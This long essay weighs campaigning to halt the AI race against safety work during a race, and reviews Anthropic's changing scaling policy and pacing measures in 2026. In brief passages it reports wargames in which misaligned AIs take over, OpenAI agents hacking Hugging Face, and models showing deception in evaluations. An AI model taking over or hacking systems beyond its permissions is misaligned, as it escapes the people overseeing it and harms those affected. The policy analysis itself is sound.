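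Uncertainty alone isn't enough of a reason either, although the three-group version of the debate defined the combined position by "deep uncertainty". Suppose you think q is equally likely to be 0.3 or 0.05. Your best choice under the model is the same as if you were sure that q is 0.175, which is to work on stopping the race if your effort would change s by more than about 1.4 times as much as it would change q. Uncertainty becomes a reason to keep both strategies going if you expect to learn more and want to be able to switch, since a field that has dismissed all its treaty experts can't replace them quickly.

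The main reason to divide the effort is diminishing returns. The first few people to work on a strategy can do the most important and obvious things, and later recruits have to look for what is left. Suppose a field has 100 people, and each strategy's gain in percentage points is the square root of the number of people working on it. One person raises s or q by one point, but 100 people raise it by only ten, and the last person adds a twentieth of a point.

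| | V if q starts at 0.3 | V if q starts at 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| All 100 on stopping the race | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| All 100 on safety under a race | 0.44 | 0.215 |
| Best division | 0.449 (81 on safety) | 0.237 (61 on safety) |

In both cases the best division beats either extreme, though not by much in the first. The optimist and the pessimist disagree by a factor of six about how well a race would go, yet they still want to move only 20 people. That fits a comment on *Plan 1 and Plan 2* that argued effort should depend more on how neglected a strategy is than on how likely you think it is to work. *Plan 1 and Plan 2* likewise argues that safety work during a race has so much more money that campaigning to stop the race may be the better investment, even for people who have less hope in it.

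Returns don't always diminish, though. A campaign might achieve almost nothing until it is big enough to win a vote, and an incomplete verification system won't persuade two governments that distrust each other to sign a treaty. In such cases, dividing the effort could leave a field with two projects that are both too small to succeed. This matters most for a single group with a small budget, because a large funder can usually afford to make both projects big enough.

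Diminishing returns are also a stronger reason for a field to divide its effort than for a single researcher to do so. One researcher changes the totals so little that her last hour of the week is worth about as much to the field as her first. Unless she gets tired or runs out of good ideas, she has little reason to divide her time and should do whatever she is best at. Suppose an alignment researcher could raise q by 0.02 points in a year or s by 0.01, while a former arms control negotiator could raise q by 0.005 points or s by 0.03. With q at 0.3, the researcher adds nearly four times as much by working on safety, and the negotiator adds more than three times as much by working on a treaty.

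A person's donations don't need to support the same strategy as their job, because the value of a donation doesn't depend on the donor's skills. Suppose Ruth works on alignment at a company and donates monthly to a campaign for a pause. She may be making good use of both her job and her donation. Her salary is large partly because the company wants her particular abilities, but the campaign can use her money as well as anyone else's.

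### Partial and failed halts

A model with two outcomes leaves out the options between a halt and a race. The AI Futures Project describes five options for an American government: Plan A, a full shutdown, letting companies race as fast as possible, slowing them by a few months while staying ahead of China, and doing that while also sabotaging Chinese AI. The government could also begin with negotiations and keep one of the racing options in reserve, which would be a national version of the combined position.

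Some fallback plans are more compatible with negotiation than others. In the project's short scenarios for the three racing options, talks fail because the United States won't let China verify American compliance. Preparing sabotage would presumably make a deal even harder to reach. Safety rules for American companies, however, would be useful with or without a deal.

The model also leaves out the possibility that a halt begins and then collapses. Kokotajlo expects that if Plan A broke down after several years, companies would resume racing with ten or even a hundred times as much computing power, so everything would happen faster than if they had never stopped.

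Suppose half of all halts collapse, and the chance of a good outcome is 0.8 after a lasting halt but only 0.2 after a collapse. The average, a, drops to 0.5. With q at 0.3, campaigning then has to move s 4.5 times as far as safety work would move q to do as much good, instead of 1.8 times. Plan A tries to deal with this by making the growth in computing power reversible. Each country could hold switches that disable the other's new data centres, or the Americans could build theirs in Mongolia and the Chinese theirs in Canada, where a rival could destroy them without starting a world war. If such measures raised the chance of a good outcome after a collapse to 0.4, the ratio would fall from 4.5 to 3. Supporters of a halt therefore need to make a collapse less dangerous as well as make a halt more likely.

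A halt can last for years and still achieve little. The AI Futures Project has run about 100 exercises in which people play governments, companies and AIs, and roughly ten began with the United States and China informally agreeing to something like Plan A. Those exercises went much better on average. In one that failed, the countries severely limited computing power without opening the research to inspection. Few people could work with the AIs, the AIs couldn't do alignment research, and after a couple of years the players weren't much better prepared. Then a new administration lifted the limits, companies raced to superintelligence, and misaligned AIs took over. Kokotajlo thinks something like this happened about twice.

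Games like these mostly reflect the players' beliefs, so they are poor evidence about how often a real halt would fail. But they show a plausible way for a halt to be useless, and they suggest that whether a halt helps depends on safety work as well as on the treaty. Research that would help developers in a race would often help researchers during a halt too. The critic in the AI Futures Project's discussion is a partial exception. This critic trusts a few theorists whose work needs very little computing power, and would be glad to see computing become scarce. A limit on chips would hardly affect those theorists but would cripple the AI-run research that Plan A relies on. Anyone who supports both a halt and safety work therefore has to decide what kind of safety work they mean.

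### Four ways to survive

*AI Survival Stories*, by Cappelen and colleagues, divides the possibilities differently. It identifies four main ways humanity could survive for thousands of years in a world that might build extremely powerful AI. Each faces a different obstacle and calls for a different kind of work.

| How humanity survives | Main obstacle | What it calls for |
|---|---|---|
| Technical plateau: nobody can work out how to build such AI | Capabilities keep improving | Reducing ordinary harms from AI |
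| Cultural plateau: humanity bans it | Everyone has to agree, though each gains by continuing | Using accidents to win a ban |
| Alignment: powerful AI has no goal that leads it to destroy people | Competition for resources and control | Alignment research, and treating AI systems well |
| Oversight: people detect and disable dangerous AI | Small risks add up over time | Monitoring and reliable ways to shut systems down |

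Stopping the race corresponds roughly to the cultural plateau, while making AI safe during a race covers both alignment and oversight, which are not fully compatible. Cappelen and colleagues suggest that if AI systems are indifferent to people, it may be safer to treat them as partners and give them rights, because trying to dominate them could provoke a conflict. But oversight requires people to watch AI systems closely and switch them off when they misbehave. Someone who has decided whether to try to stop the race could still have to choose between alignment and oversight.

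Most campaigners want a temporary halt, which is too short to count as a cultural plateau by this definition. After a 15-year ban, for example, humanity would still have to survive whatever it built next. A temporary halt is a way to improve the chances of alignment and oversight by giving researchers more time. So people who want to stop the race "until it is safe" still need safety work to succeed eventually, unlike those who want to stop it forever.

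Cappelen and colleagues treat the four possibilities as layers of protection, like slices of Swiss cheese. Humanity is destroyed only if a threat gets through the holes in every layer. They calculate the chance of destruction by multiplying the chances that each layer fails, given that the earlier ones have failed. They imagine a "cultural plateau fan" who gives the four layers, in the order of the table, chances of working of 5%, 30%, 20% and 10%. The chance of destruction is then 0.95 × 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.9, or about 48%. For an "alignment fan" who gives them 10%, 20%, 50% and 40%, it is about 22%.

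Each fan can also use these figures to decide what to work on. Adding ten points to the chance of a ban would lower the first fan's risk by 6.8 points, while adding ten points to alignment would lower it by 6.0. For the second fan, the same changes would lower the risk by 2.7 and 4.3 points. If all the layers are equally easy to strengthen, each fan does best by strengthening the one they already trust more. But the first fan loses little by working on alignment instead, and would do better to work on it if it were 15% easier to improve.

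The layers can fail together, however. If governments refuse a ban because they don't want to give up the benefits of AI, they may also refuse to pay for good monitoring, and companies in the race that follows will have less time for alignment. This affects estimates of q, which is the chance of a good outcome in a world where attempts to stop the race have already failed. Such a world probably has less cooperative governments than the average one. Someone who put the general chance that alignment goes well at 0.3 might lower it to 0.2 after imagining that world. To do as much good, campaigning would then have to move s only 1.5 times as far as safety work would move q, rather than 1.8 times.

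## Is the combined position a cover for racing?

Even if the combined position is coherent, it could still be an excuse for racing. In October 2025, commenting on *Which side of the AI safety community are you in?*, TsviBT called the group that wants to put resources into both strategies "fake" and said it really belonged with the people who focus on building superintelligence safely. He thought those people were fake too, because they pretended to understand a problem that nobody yet understands.

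### What "fake" meant

At first this sounded like a claim about honesty. Another commenter objected that people can sincerely hold a view that TsviBT considers confused. TsviBT answered that most people who say they support both strategies aren't like that, and present themselves deceptively. The other commenter accepted that some do but doubted that most do, and neither offered figures.

In more practical terms, TsviBT guessed that almost nobody currently meets the conditions for someone like a funder to treat them as genuinely holding the combined position, though he could plausibly be wrong. He argued that if most of a cake is poison, you just call it a poisonous cake. The other commenter replied that nobody calls a group male just because 90% of its members are men, and that a composite picture of 20 people, 12 of them AI fakes, would be a picture of both real and fake people.

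The two comparisons lead to different advice. A funder with ten applicants can turn down nine and support the tenth, but nobody can pick the poison out of a cake. TsviBT answered that a camp attracts and directs money, jobs and influence more or less as a unit. If so, the sincere members may make things worse, because their good reputation brings in resources for the others to direct. That would be a serious problem, but whether it happens depends on who makes the decisions in particular organisations, which the discussion didn't examine.

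The commenter who had promoted *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* while doing alignment research asked whether that made them a fake member of the camp. TsviBT was a bit more inclined to believe this person, but he said the answer would depend on how they behaved where power was at stake, such as in company governance, funding decisions, public debate and hiring advice. He added that somebody with no say in such matters hardly counted as a member.

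His opponent pointed out that he had by now narrowed his claim from most people who state the position to the few who have power. The narrower claim is more plausible and matters more to the outcome, but it doesn't justify calling an ordinary researcher a fake.

TsviBT asked his opponent to name two or three of the camp's biggest representatives, either prominent researchers or very rich funders. The opponent complained that he would call anyone they named dishonest. They then named themselves, though they controlled only small amounts of money, and several people at Open Philanthropy, which had funded technical safety work, public education and geopolitical work that might lead to agreements.

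This is a reasonable example of a funder dividing its money, but a weaker example of one supporting a halt. *Plan 1 and Plan 2* warns that a lot of AI policy work does nothing to stop the race, and that much of it hardly reduces extinction risk. The post doesn't claim to know why so little money goes to stopping the race. Open Philanthropy might not want a halt, or its staff might feel uncomfortable asking for something so far outside mainstream politics. Outsiders also misunderstand funders. *lukeprog's quick takes* complains of a growing number of misconceptions about what Open Philanthropy's catastrophic risks team funds and why.

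Much of the argument arose because the two sides were describing different things. TsviBT wanted to describe actual clusters of people and organisations. He thought public statements about AI risk were a poor guide because they were so often insincere, especially among those who matter most. He gave the example of people at The Curve, an AI conference, who he said did fake alignment work and directly supported racing. The commenter who had proposed the three groups was mapping the honest disagreements among people who worry about AI. This commenter agreed that insincerity was a real problem, but found that most self-described members of the AI safety community seemed to mean what they said.

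A similar argument took place on the Effective Altruism Forum, where somebody shared *Which side of the AI safety community are you in?* and added that the bulk of the movement, or at least most of its money and power, had sided with racing. Another user answered with a poll of 39 forum users:

| Preferred policy | Share of voters |
|---|---|
| Never build AGI | 13% |
| Pause AI now in some form | 26% |
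| Pause after a particular event or threshold | 21% |
| Some other regulation | 31% |
| Neutral | 5% |
| Accelerate AI in a safe US laboratory | 5% |

Three fifths of the voters wanted a halt of some kind, and about two people wanted to accelerate. The original poster welcomed the result but pointed out that the voters included no large donors and nobody representing Open Philanthropy or the movement's other main organisations. Most of the movement's members could favour a pause while its money goes to something else. The poll is decent evidence only about members who answer polls.

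### Sincere people in biased company

*Plan 1 and Plan 2* offers an explanation in which far fewer people are lying. It divides the people who work on safety under a race into two types. "Type 2" people earnestly want to help humanity and have concluded that this work is the best way to do so. "Type 3" people want status, and have persuaded themselves that they need to build superintelligence first because they would do it most safely. A Type 3 person who is asked to do something for a halt will find a reason not to.

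The two types often work in the same places and share friends. According to the post, conformity and "belief osmosis", the gradual absorption of views from the people around them, then make sincere people more reluctant to support a halt. The post calls this oversimplified and notes that there is a spectrum between the types. If it is roughly right, though, everyone in an office could refuse to endorse a halt even though only a few of them had a selfish reason to.

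Osmosis also makes agreement less informative. Suppose you think alignment is as likely to be tractable as not, and a company researcher tells you it is tractable. If 90% of such researchers would say so when it was true, and 80% when it was false, your estimate should rise only from 50% to 53%. Ten researchers who had reached this view independently would raise it to 76%, but if nine of them had picked it up from the tenth, it should still rise only to 53%.

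Statements against a person's interests are stronger evidence. With the same invented numbers, a company researcher who says alignment is *not* tractable should raise your confidence that it isn't from 50% to 67%, because so few would say so if it were false. This is a reason to pay particular attention when Evan Hubinger of Anthropic calls alignment a hard, unsolved problem, or when OpenAI researchers sign a petition for a slowdown.

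One commenter on *Plan 1 and Plan 2* listed ten biases that could lead people to work on AI safety during a race for bad reasons. Several concern a person's place in the world, such as wanting money, importance, some control over the big forces at work, or status among the world's most powerful people. Others concern comfort, such as not wanting to look weird in front of friends, or preferring to think that things are basically okay and that no big change of plans is necessary. The commenter also listed an inability to do nothing, a distrust of abstract arguments, and annoyance with people who make you feel bad or who miss the point when they argue about AI.

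The commenter thought the remedy depended on which of these motives was strongest. If people mainly fear looking weird, a successful book can make it respectable to say that AI might kill everyone. If they mainly want to feel important and in control, a book won't be enough, and somebody needs to offer them important work that doesn't speed up the race. On this view, you don't have to cure people of a bias if you can make it harmless. Making it harmless seems more promising than accusing them of it, at least for people who can choose what they work on.

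A critic replied that believing in the plan out of a desire to feel in control was already insincere. The critic also thought it wasn't respectable for researchers to claim they can build safe AGI and then decline to defend the claim in public against strong technical criticism. The critic didn't accept lacking the pessimists' intuitions as a defence, because a real scientist would be open to debate.

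The commenter who wrote the list disagreed, having met people who understood the whole argument and still sincerely rejected parts of it. Bias rather than argument could account for anywhere from 1% to 99% of a person's position. So a conversation can go wrong when one person correctly notices that the other is rationalising somewhere in their position, while the other correctly insists that they aren't doing so on the point under discussion.

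These impressions come from people who were willing to talk. The critic added that most such people don't decide whether capabilities research continues. That is a good objection to generalising from rank-and-file researchers to executives, but the commenter didn't generalise that way and suspected that company leaders were "fake" in a different way from their staff.

Safety work can provide cover for racing even if no one is biased. Another commenter on the post argued that people who work only on safety under a race signal to the public that they consider the risk acceptable. Supporters of racing can then point to these experts and ask why they aren't calling for a stop if the danger is so great. The simplest remedy is for the experts to say publicly that they would prefer a stop. This takes almost no research time, but a nervous employee may still find it risky.

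### Do people who want a halt have the same biases?

Most of the ten could also push someone towards stopping the race. Campaigning to save the world is at least as good a way to feel important as working on a model's training. A person who can't bear to do nothing can organise a protest. Someone whose friends all expect doom would look weird if they said alignment was going fairly well. The threads under both posts show that the two kinds of annoyance work the same way on both sides.

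Some of the biases can work in either direction. People may distrust abstract arguments too much, or be so impressed by an elegant one that they ignore untidy evidence from actual systems. Some find it comforting to believe that things are basically fine, while others would rather believe in a catastrophe that explains their fear. Past failure, such as that of MIRI's main line of research, may also bias researchers, because it is easier to accept that you couldn't solve a problem if you think nobody can. None of this shows that MIRI is wrong, and its staff could say that years of failure taught them how hard the problem is.

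One commenter under Tegmark's post used to believe "let's build it before someone evil", but abandoned that view after realising how hard alignment is. They recalled explaining to a few people at MIRI in early 2017 why neural networks would obviously become AGI by 2027. Those people didn't find it obvious, which seriously damaged MIRI's credibility with the commenter. At the time, the commenter sincerely thought that alignment was hard but no harder than other problems the field regularly solved, and that the people warning them were ignoring evidence. They now think they were wrong about alignment but right about the people at MIRI.

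The two sides have unequal financial incentives. A researcher at a leading company may own shares that a halt would make worthless, while few campaigners get rich by opposing AI. A campaign group can depend on alarm for its donations, but the sums are much smaller. It is therefore reasonable to be somewhat more skeptical of company staff who argue for continuing than of campaigners who argue for stopping. But it would be a mistake to dismiss the staff's arguments without examining them, because a biased person can still have a good argument.

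### What safetywashing is

When TsviBT accused the safe-building group of "washing", another commenter asked whether he meant safetywashing. The term, modelled on greenwashing, means presenting work as a contribution to safety when it mainly serves capability or reputation. TsviBT accepted the word but suggested "mistake-theory-washing" as an alternative. He seems to have meant treating a conflict of interests as an honest difference of opinion.

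Outsiders can't easily measure motives, but they can check whether a claimed safety improvement is more than ordinary progress in capabilities. Richard Ren and colleagues (2024) tried to do this in *Safetywashing*. They statistically combined dozens of language models' results on standard tests of knowledge and reasoning into one general capability score for each model, then checked how closely the models' results on safety benchmarks followed those scores.

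Scores on many safety benchmarks closely followed models' general capabilities, and also rose with the computing power developers used in training. TruthfulQA, for instance, tests whether models repeat common misconceptions, and more capable models tend to do better on it. A company could train a larger model, report a higher score and call it progress on honesty, even though safety researchers had contributed nothing.

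How closely calibration tracks general capability can depend heavily on the measure. Calibration means that a model's confidence matches how often it is right. One popular measure, the Brier score, takes the difference between the model's stated probability and the result (1 if it was right, 0 if it was wrong), squares it and averages over all the questions. Lower is better. Suppose one model is 60% sure of every answer and gets 60% of them right, while another is 90% sure and gets 90% right. Both are perfectly calibrated, so both would score zero on a measure of calibration error alone, but the less knowledgeable model has a Brier score of 0.24 and the more knowledgeable one 0.09. Ren and colleagues found that the Brier score follows general capability closely, while a measure of calibration error follows it much less closely.

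They recommend that safety researchers concentrate on properties that don't improve automatically as models become more capable. This is sensible advice for a field with limited staff, since the companies will pay for general capability anyway. It is also relevant to the combined position, because a funder who thinks it is paying for safety may be paying for a better product.

A close correlation doesn't prove that a benchmark is useless, though, since a model that makes fewer factual mistakes is safer in some uses. Nor does a weak correlation show that a benchmark measures anything important, since a test of how often a model uses a particular word would probably correlate weakly too. The correlation is also poor evidence of anyone's sincerity, because an honest researcher can choose a bad benchmark and a cynical company can fund excellent safety research to look good.

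### Tests of sincerity

Public support for a halt is the easiest thing to check. Tegmark says in his post that he personally invited the heads of all the leading American AI companies to sign the 2025 superintelligence statement, and none did. Altman, Hassabis and Amodei had signed the 2023 extinction statement, so their absence from this one is useful evidence that they don't support the prohibition it calls for, or won't say so. It doesn't show that they oppose every kind of halt.

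People gave other reasons for not signing. A commenter from OpenAI thought the statement was too vague to become good law and that a prohibition would drive development into secrecy, which would be terrible for safety. Another commenter agreed with the statement's safety condition but disliked the requirement of public support, noting that smallpox vaccines and seatbelt laws had also been unpopular. Another reason was fear of harming one's career. The OpenAI commenter encouraged colleagues to sign if they wanted to, and knew of nobody there who had suffered for supporting SB 1047, a Californian AI safety bill. Others replied that nobody could promise protection from future managers or employers.

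Asking people who decline to sign what kind of halt they *would* support is more revealing. Someone who thinks the statement is vague should be able to suggest better wording, and someone who objects to every version probably doesn't want a halt. Signing doesn't show much commitment either, because most outsiders give up nothing by doing it. A detailed proposal such as the one in *Introducing Plan A* is stronger evidence, because it takes a lot of work and gives critics something specific to attack.

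Sincerity is harder to fake when it requires a sacrifice. An employee who campaigns for a treaty that would make her valuable shares worthless almost certainly means it. But keeping her job and shares wouldn't show that she was insincere, since she may honestly believe that she does more good inside the company. It can also be hard to tell why someone made a sacrifice. People who leave a company because they are tired or dislike their managers may decide as they go that they are leaving on principle. Campaigners who lose money can also gain a great deal of respect from their friends, so you can't tell how much they sacrificed without knowing what they value.

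Funders leave better records than individuals do. A foundation that says it supports both strategies should have paid for some work that would help to stop the race, not just for "AI policy". But the split in its funding is weak evidence of whether it is sincere. As the earlier calculations showed, someone trying only to maximise the chance of a good outcome might still give one strategy four fifths of the effort. A small share for treaty work could mean that the funder is insincere, that it found few good applicants, or that it thinks other people will pay. The rejected applications would be more informative, though funders seldom publish them. If a foundation repeatedly turned down strong proposals for a halt while accepting mediocre technical ones, its claim to support both strategies would look insincere.

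TsviBT's suggestion of looking at hiring advice is a good way to judge people who don't control any money. Suppose a well-known researcher says both strategies matter but has sent 30 promising graduates to leading companies and none to treaty work. She isn't hedging in the part of her work where she has the most influence. She might still be giving each graduate good advice, if all 30 were gifted programmers with no interest in politics.

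People can also say in advance what would change their minds. Ruth, the company researcher who hopes for a treaty, might write to three friends in January that she will publicly call for a halt if her team finds the same kind of deception in two successive models, or if her employer releases a system over the team's written objections. If the second model shows the same deception in June, she can still change her mind about the test, perhaps for a good reason, but she can't easily pretend that she always thought the result unimportant.

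This works only if the conditions are specific and reasonably likely to be met. "If it becomes too dangerous" would be as empty a condition for her as it is for a company. A promise to resign if AI causes a million deaths is precise but nearly useless, since by then her resignation would make little difference. Campaigners could likewise name the experimental results that would persuade them development can safely continue. A campaigner who can't think of any may still be right about the danger, but has little reason to complain that people at the companies never change their minds.

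## Do companies that call for a slowdown act on it?

Companies can also say in advance what would make them stop. Anthropic began to do this in March 2023 with *Core views on AI safety*, which describes three scenarios for how hard alignment could turn out to be and gives the company a different job in each.

Anthropic expected that if alignment is easy, meaning existing methods are nearly good enough, its safety work would mostly bring AI's benefits sooner. If alignment is hard but achievable, Anthropic's main job would be to identify the risks and spread safe ways of training powerful systems. If alignment is essentially impossible, the company would collect evidence of that and "sound the alarm" so that the world's institutions could prevent anyone from building dangerous AI. If the situation were slightly less hopeless, it might instead push for a halt while everyone worked on safety.

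This is a version of the combined position. Anthropic wrote that it might prefer the transition to take centuries, but that it had to prepare for what it expected to happen. It is hard to know which scenario the world is in. Anthropic warned that the worst case could look like the best one until very powerful systems exist, so it should assume that things might be bad until it had enough evidence otherwise. It deferred the question of how much evidence would be enough.

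Andy Matuschak, an independent researcher, found the essay unpersuasive because it hardly discussed incentives. In *Anthropic*, his notes on the essay, he pointed out that the company and its founders, funders and employees would all have enormous incentives to accelerate. Anthropic did acknowledge a trade-off. It thought serious safety research needed the largest models, but it had held back its first Claude model in 2022 until the gap between Claude and the best public systems shrank. A critic on the Effective Altruism Forum, in *What could be more topical on the EAF*, claims that Anthropic's leaders gave early investors and staff the impression that it would release only "second-best" models. What they said in private is hard to check, but Anthropic's releases clearly changed, and it later released Claude 3 Opus and other models that it described as advancing the frontier.

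### What happened to the promise to pause

In September 2023 Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, which defined AI Safety Levels, sets of precautions based on how dangerous its models might be. According to PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*, the original policy said that this system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if the precautions did not keep pace with the models. The promise applied only to Anthropic and did not depend on what its rivals did.

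Anthropic kept the promise through several revisions but gave itself more flexibility. In October 2024 it replaced fixed tests with a written argument that a model was far enough from the danger threshold, and raised the maximum time between full assessments from three months to six. In March 2025 it dropped a commitment to define the tests for the next safety level before it reached the current one. That May it stopped requiring one of its security standards to protect against sophisticated insiders. It gave reasons for these changes, including that fixed tests can miss new kinds of risk. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described the policy as a commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards.

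Anthropic dropped that commitment on 24 February 2026, when it rewrote the policy as version 3.0. Anthropic (2026) said it based the new version on what it had learned in more than two years about the policy's strengths and shortcomings. In *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, written for the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund call it the most significant update so far. In a statement to Business Insider, reported in Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses*, the company blamed "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation.

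Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, justifies the change with the familiar argument that a careful developer who pauses alone leaves the race to careless ones. Anthropic therefore separates what it plans to do anyway from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and says it can't commit to the industry-wide part alone. Its remaining promises to delay depend on its rivals:

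| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has, or will soon have, a "highly capable" model, and clearly no rival will have one soon | Delay as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead |
| All rivals at or near that level can make such an argument | Delay until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs |
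| A rival has a much better precaution that Anthropic could afford | Try hard to match it, but not necessarily delay |

Anthropic's promise for when it is in the lead is a written commitment to spend that lead. If CA23 is right that the lead will be less than a month, the slowdown would be short. The table also leaves out a close race against a careless rival, which is the situation most people worry about. Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" pausing in cases the table doesn't cover, but it doesn't commit to doing so.

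A lot also depends on how "highly capable" is defined. A model qualifies if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI has plausibly helped to double the pace of progress and looks likely to speed it up further. In July Anthropic clarified that AI progress has to be accelerating overall, so the threshold would not be met if AI tools made research dramatically faster but other things slowed it down by as much. METR estimates that Anthropic's progress has roughly doubled, largely because of AI, which is very close to the threshold, but Anthropic itself decides whether the threshold has been met.

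The policy does set other requirements that Anthropic must meet even if no other company does the same. It has to publish a risk report every three to six months. If it goes ahead with a dangerous model mainly because other companies' models are dangerous anyway, its board and the trust that helps to oversee it must explicitly approve the report. The report must also say what Anthropic has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. These rules make it harder for the company to take a large risk quietly, but they don't require it to stop.

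People disagree about whether Anthropic broke its word when it changed its Responsible Scaling Policy. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal defence of the change by someone involved in it, points out that Anthropic could always revise the policy and had warned that it might if rivals made no similar commitments. But its author accepts that people easily got the impression of a binding promise, and that Anthropic is responsible for this. A commenter on the LessWrong copy says that Anthropic employees told them more than a dozen times that the policy did bind the company. According to Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, many outsiders who follow the company closely think it broke its commitments, and now expect it to make some effort on safety but nothing that would much interfere with its business plans.

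The detailed terms support Anthropic, but the commenter's argument is stronger. People wanted the promise for situations where competition made it hard to keep, and Anthropic withdrew it because of competition.

### The summer of 2026

In June, Anthropic warned that AI might soon begin to build its own successors, a process called recursive self-improvement. Stokel-Walker (2026) reported in *Anthropic warns AI may soon begin recursive self-improvement* that the company wanted AI companies, including itself, to prepare for a coordinated slowdown if that happened.

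*Pacing the Frontier* (2026), the statement that several OpenAI researchers signed, came out the following month. It asks the US government to "support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools" for deliberately pacing automated AI development. It was signed by 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies, including Dario Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, and DeepMind's Shane Legg.

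The signatories want governments to make a slowdown possible in case society needs one, but they don't ask anyone to slow down yet. The statement depends entirely on government action and, like the 2023 extinction statement, commits no company to anything.

Some of the signatories' comments go further than the statement, and some are more cautious. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, wrote that the effort would work only if it was international, and that a bad implementation could make things worse. John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, signed to help establish that people in the industry know a slowdown may be needed. He also wanted the companies to start designing the mechanisms before the government got involved. This is a good suggestion, since nothing in the statement prevents them from doing so.

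Jacob Coxon, one of Anthropic's leading researchers, resigned in September. He told the BBC that without a slowdown there was "a strong chance that we could all die in the immediate future", TechRadar's *Pacing The Frontier* reports.

### Amodei's three steps

On 12 September, shortly after Coxon's warning, Amodei (2026) called for a slower pace in an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He says two things changed his mind. The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build AI. The second was that OpenAI's agents had hacked Hugging Face, which alarmed him. He feared that within 6–12 months a more capable but equally misaligned swarm might take over the entire internet and do perhaps hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. He also acknowledged similar but less severe incidents at Anthropic.

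His plan has three steps, which companies and governments need not take strictly in order:

- Each frontier company gives outside evaluators ongoing access like an employee's, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents. Anthropic committed to this alone.
- Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress. This depends on rivals, and also on governments, because some kinds of agreement between competitors are legally difficult.
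- Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance. This depends on governments.

Amodei says that pacing means companies would keep training models but take enough time to make them safe. He thinks an earlier pause would have made little sense, because studying the alignment of 2023's models was like doing experiments on bacteria to learn about human psychology. Today's models are much more informative, and he thinks an extra year or two before AI reaches critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk. This is a reasonable explanation of why he didn't support a pause earlier, but a pause then would also have given governments more time to build the tools that the July signatories say are missing.

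Karpf (2026) reports in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Sam Altman and Elon Musk both responded favourably to Amodei's plan. Karpf agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but asks why the industry should regulate itself. He points out that Anthropic was winning the race, preparing to sell shares to the public and telling investors about a possible market of $30 trillion. A slowdown that keeps every company in its current position would suit the one in front. That is a reason to have somebody else design the slowdown, although Amodei's plan does call for governments to require his rivals to give the same access.

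The two governments that matter most were unenthusiastic. President Trump told reporters that America was ahead of China and that he wanted to keep it that way, since "whoever wins AI, wins". Beijing called the appeals for a slowdown fearmongering from a "Cold War playbook", and a foreign ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, said that confrontation would only disrupt the global governance of AI. Amodei had written that a Chinese lead would gravely endanger the world, and he wants to keep restricting exports to China while negotiating with it, so it isn't surprising that the Chinese government didn't see this as an offer. There has been a little progress since then. The White House has set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed.

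### Evaluators in the office

Anthropic acted fairly quickly on the step it could take alone. Its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published about a month after the essay, announced that a team from METR had started to receive employee-like access. The company was also working with SecureBio and Accenture, and had signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators.

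Anthropic gave six METR employees company equipment, desks and the use of internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic kept the right to make them redact sensitive findings, and used it heavily in METR's first assessment. METR could still freely publish its overall conclusions about risk. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that might speed up other developers. A company that sincerely wanted a slower race would have this reason to redact, but so would one protecting its lead, and the public can't tell from the redactions which one Anthropic is.

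Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR isn't independent enough, that it has too few staff, and that Anthropic can revoke any authority it has. Amodei had compared the evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. Gyges replies that METR admits some of its staff have strong social ties to people at AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. An accountant with such ties to a client would often have to withdraw from the audit.

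The point about authority is stronger, since a bank can't dismiss its supervisor. But METR has shown it is willing to embarrass Anthropic. In October, its *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report* called the company's risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". So the arrangement does more to inform outsiders than to restrain the company.

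### Fourteen days

Anthropic went public in November with a record-breaking debut on the Nasdaq. On November 30, Amodei announced the company's first measures to slow itself down. After training each model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will wait 14 days before using it for research on making future models more capable. It calls this an experiment. It has also delayed the start of pre-training, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay and that he would extend it if he wasn't satisfied with safety by then, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026).

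Both measures bind only Anthropic. But Amodei recommended an industry-wide waiting period of 60 to 90 days, which a government agency could extend. Anthropic has adopted a period about a fifth as long.

Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, estimates that the waits would gain humanity 84 days if it takes six more generations of models to reach the point of no return and nothing happens during the waits. This estimate is generous because researchers would continue working during each wait with the company's previous model, which is only slightly worse. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, and Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, account for this continued research using forecasting models from the AI Futures Project.

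| Milestone and source | Delay from a 14-day wait | Delay from a longer wait |
|---|---|---|
| AI fully automates AI research (Lifland) | About 2 weeks | About 2 months (60–90 days' wait) |
| AI can do nearly all white-collar work (Lifland) | About 4 weeks | 3.5–5 months (60–90 days' wait) |
| Superintelligence (Gould and Bostock) | 37 days | 126 days (60 days' wait) |

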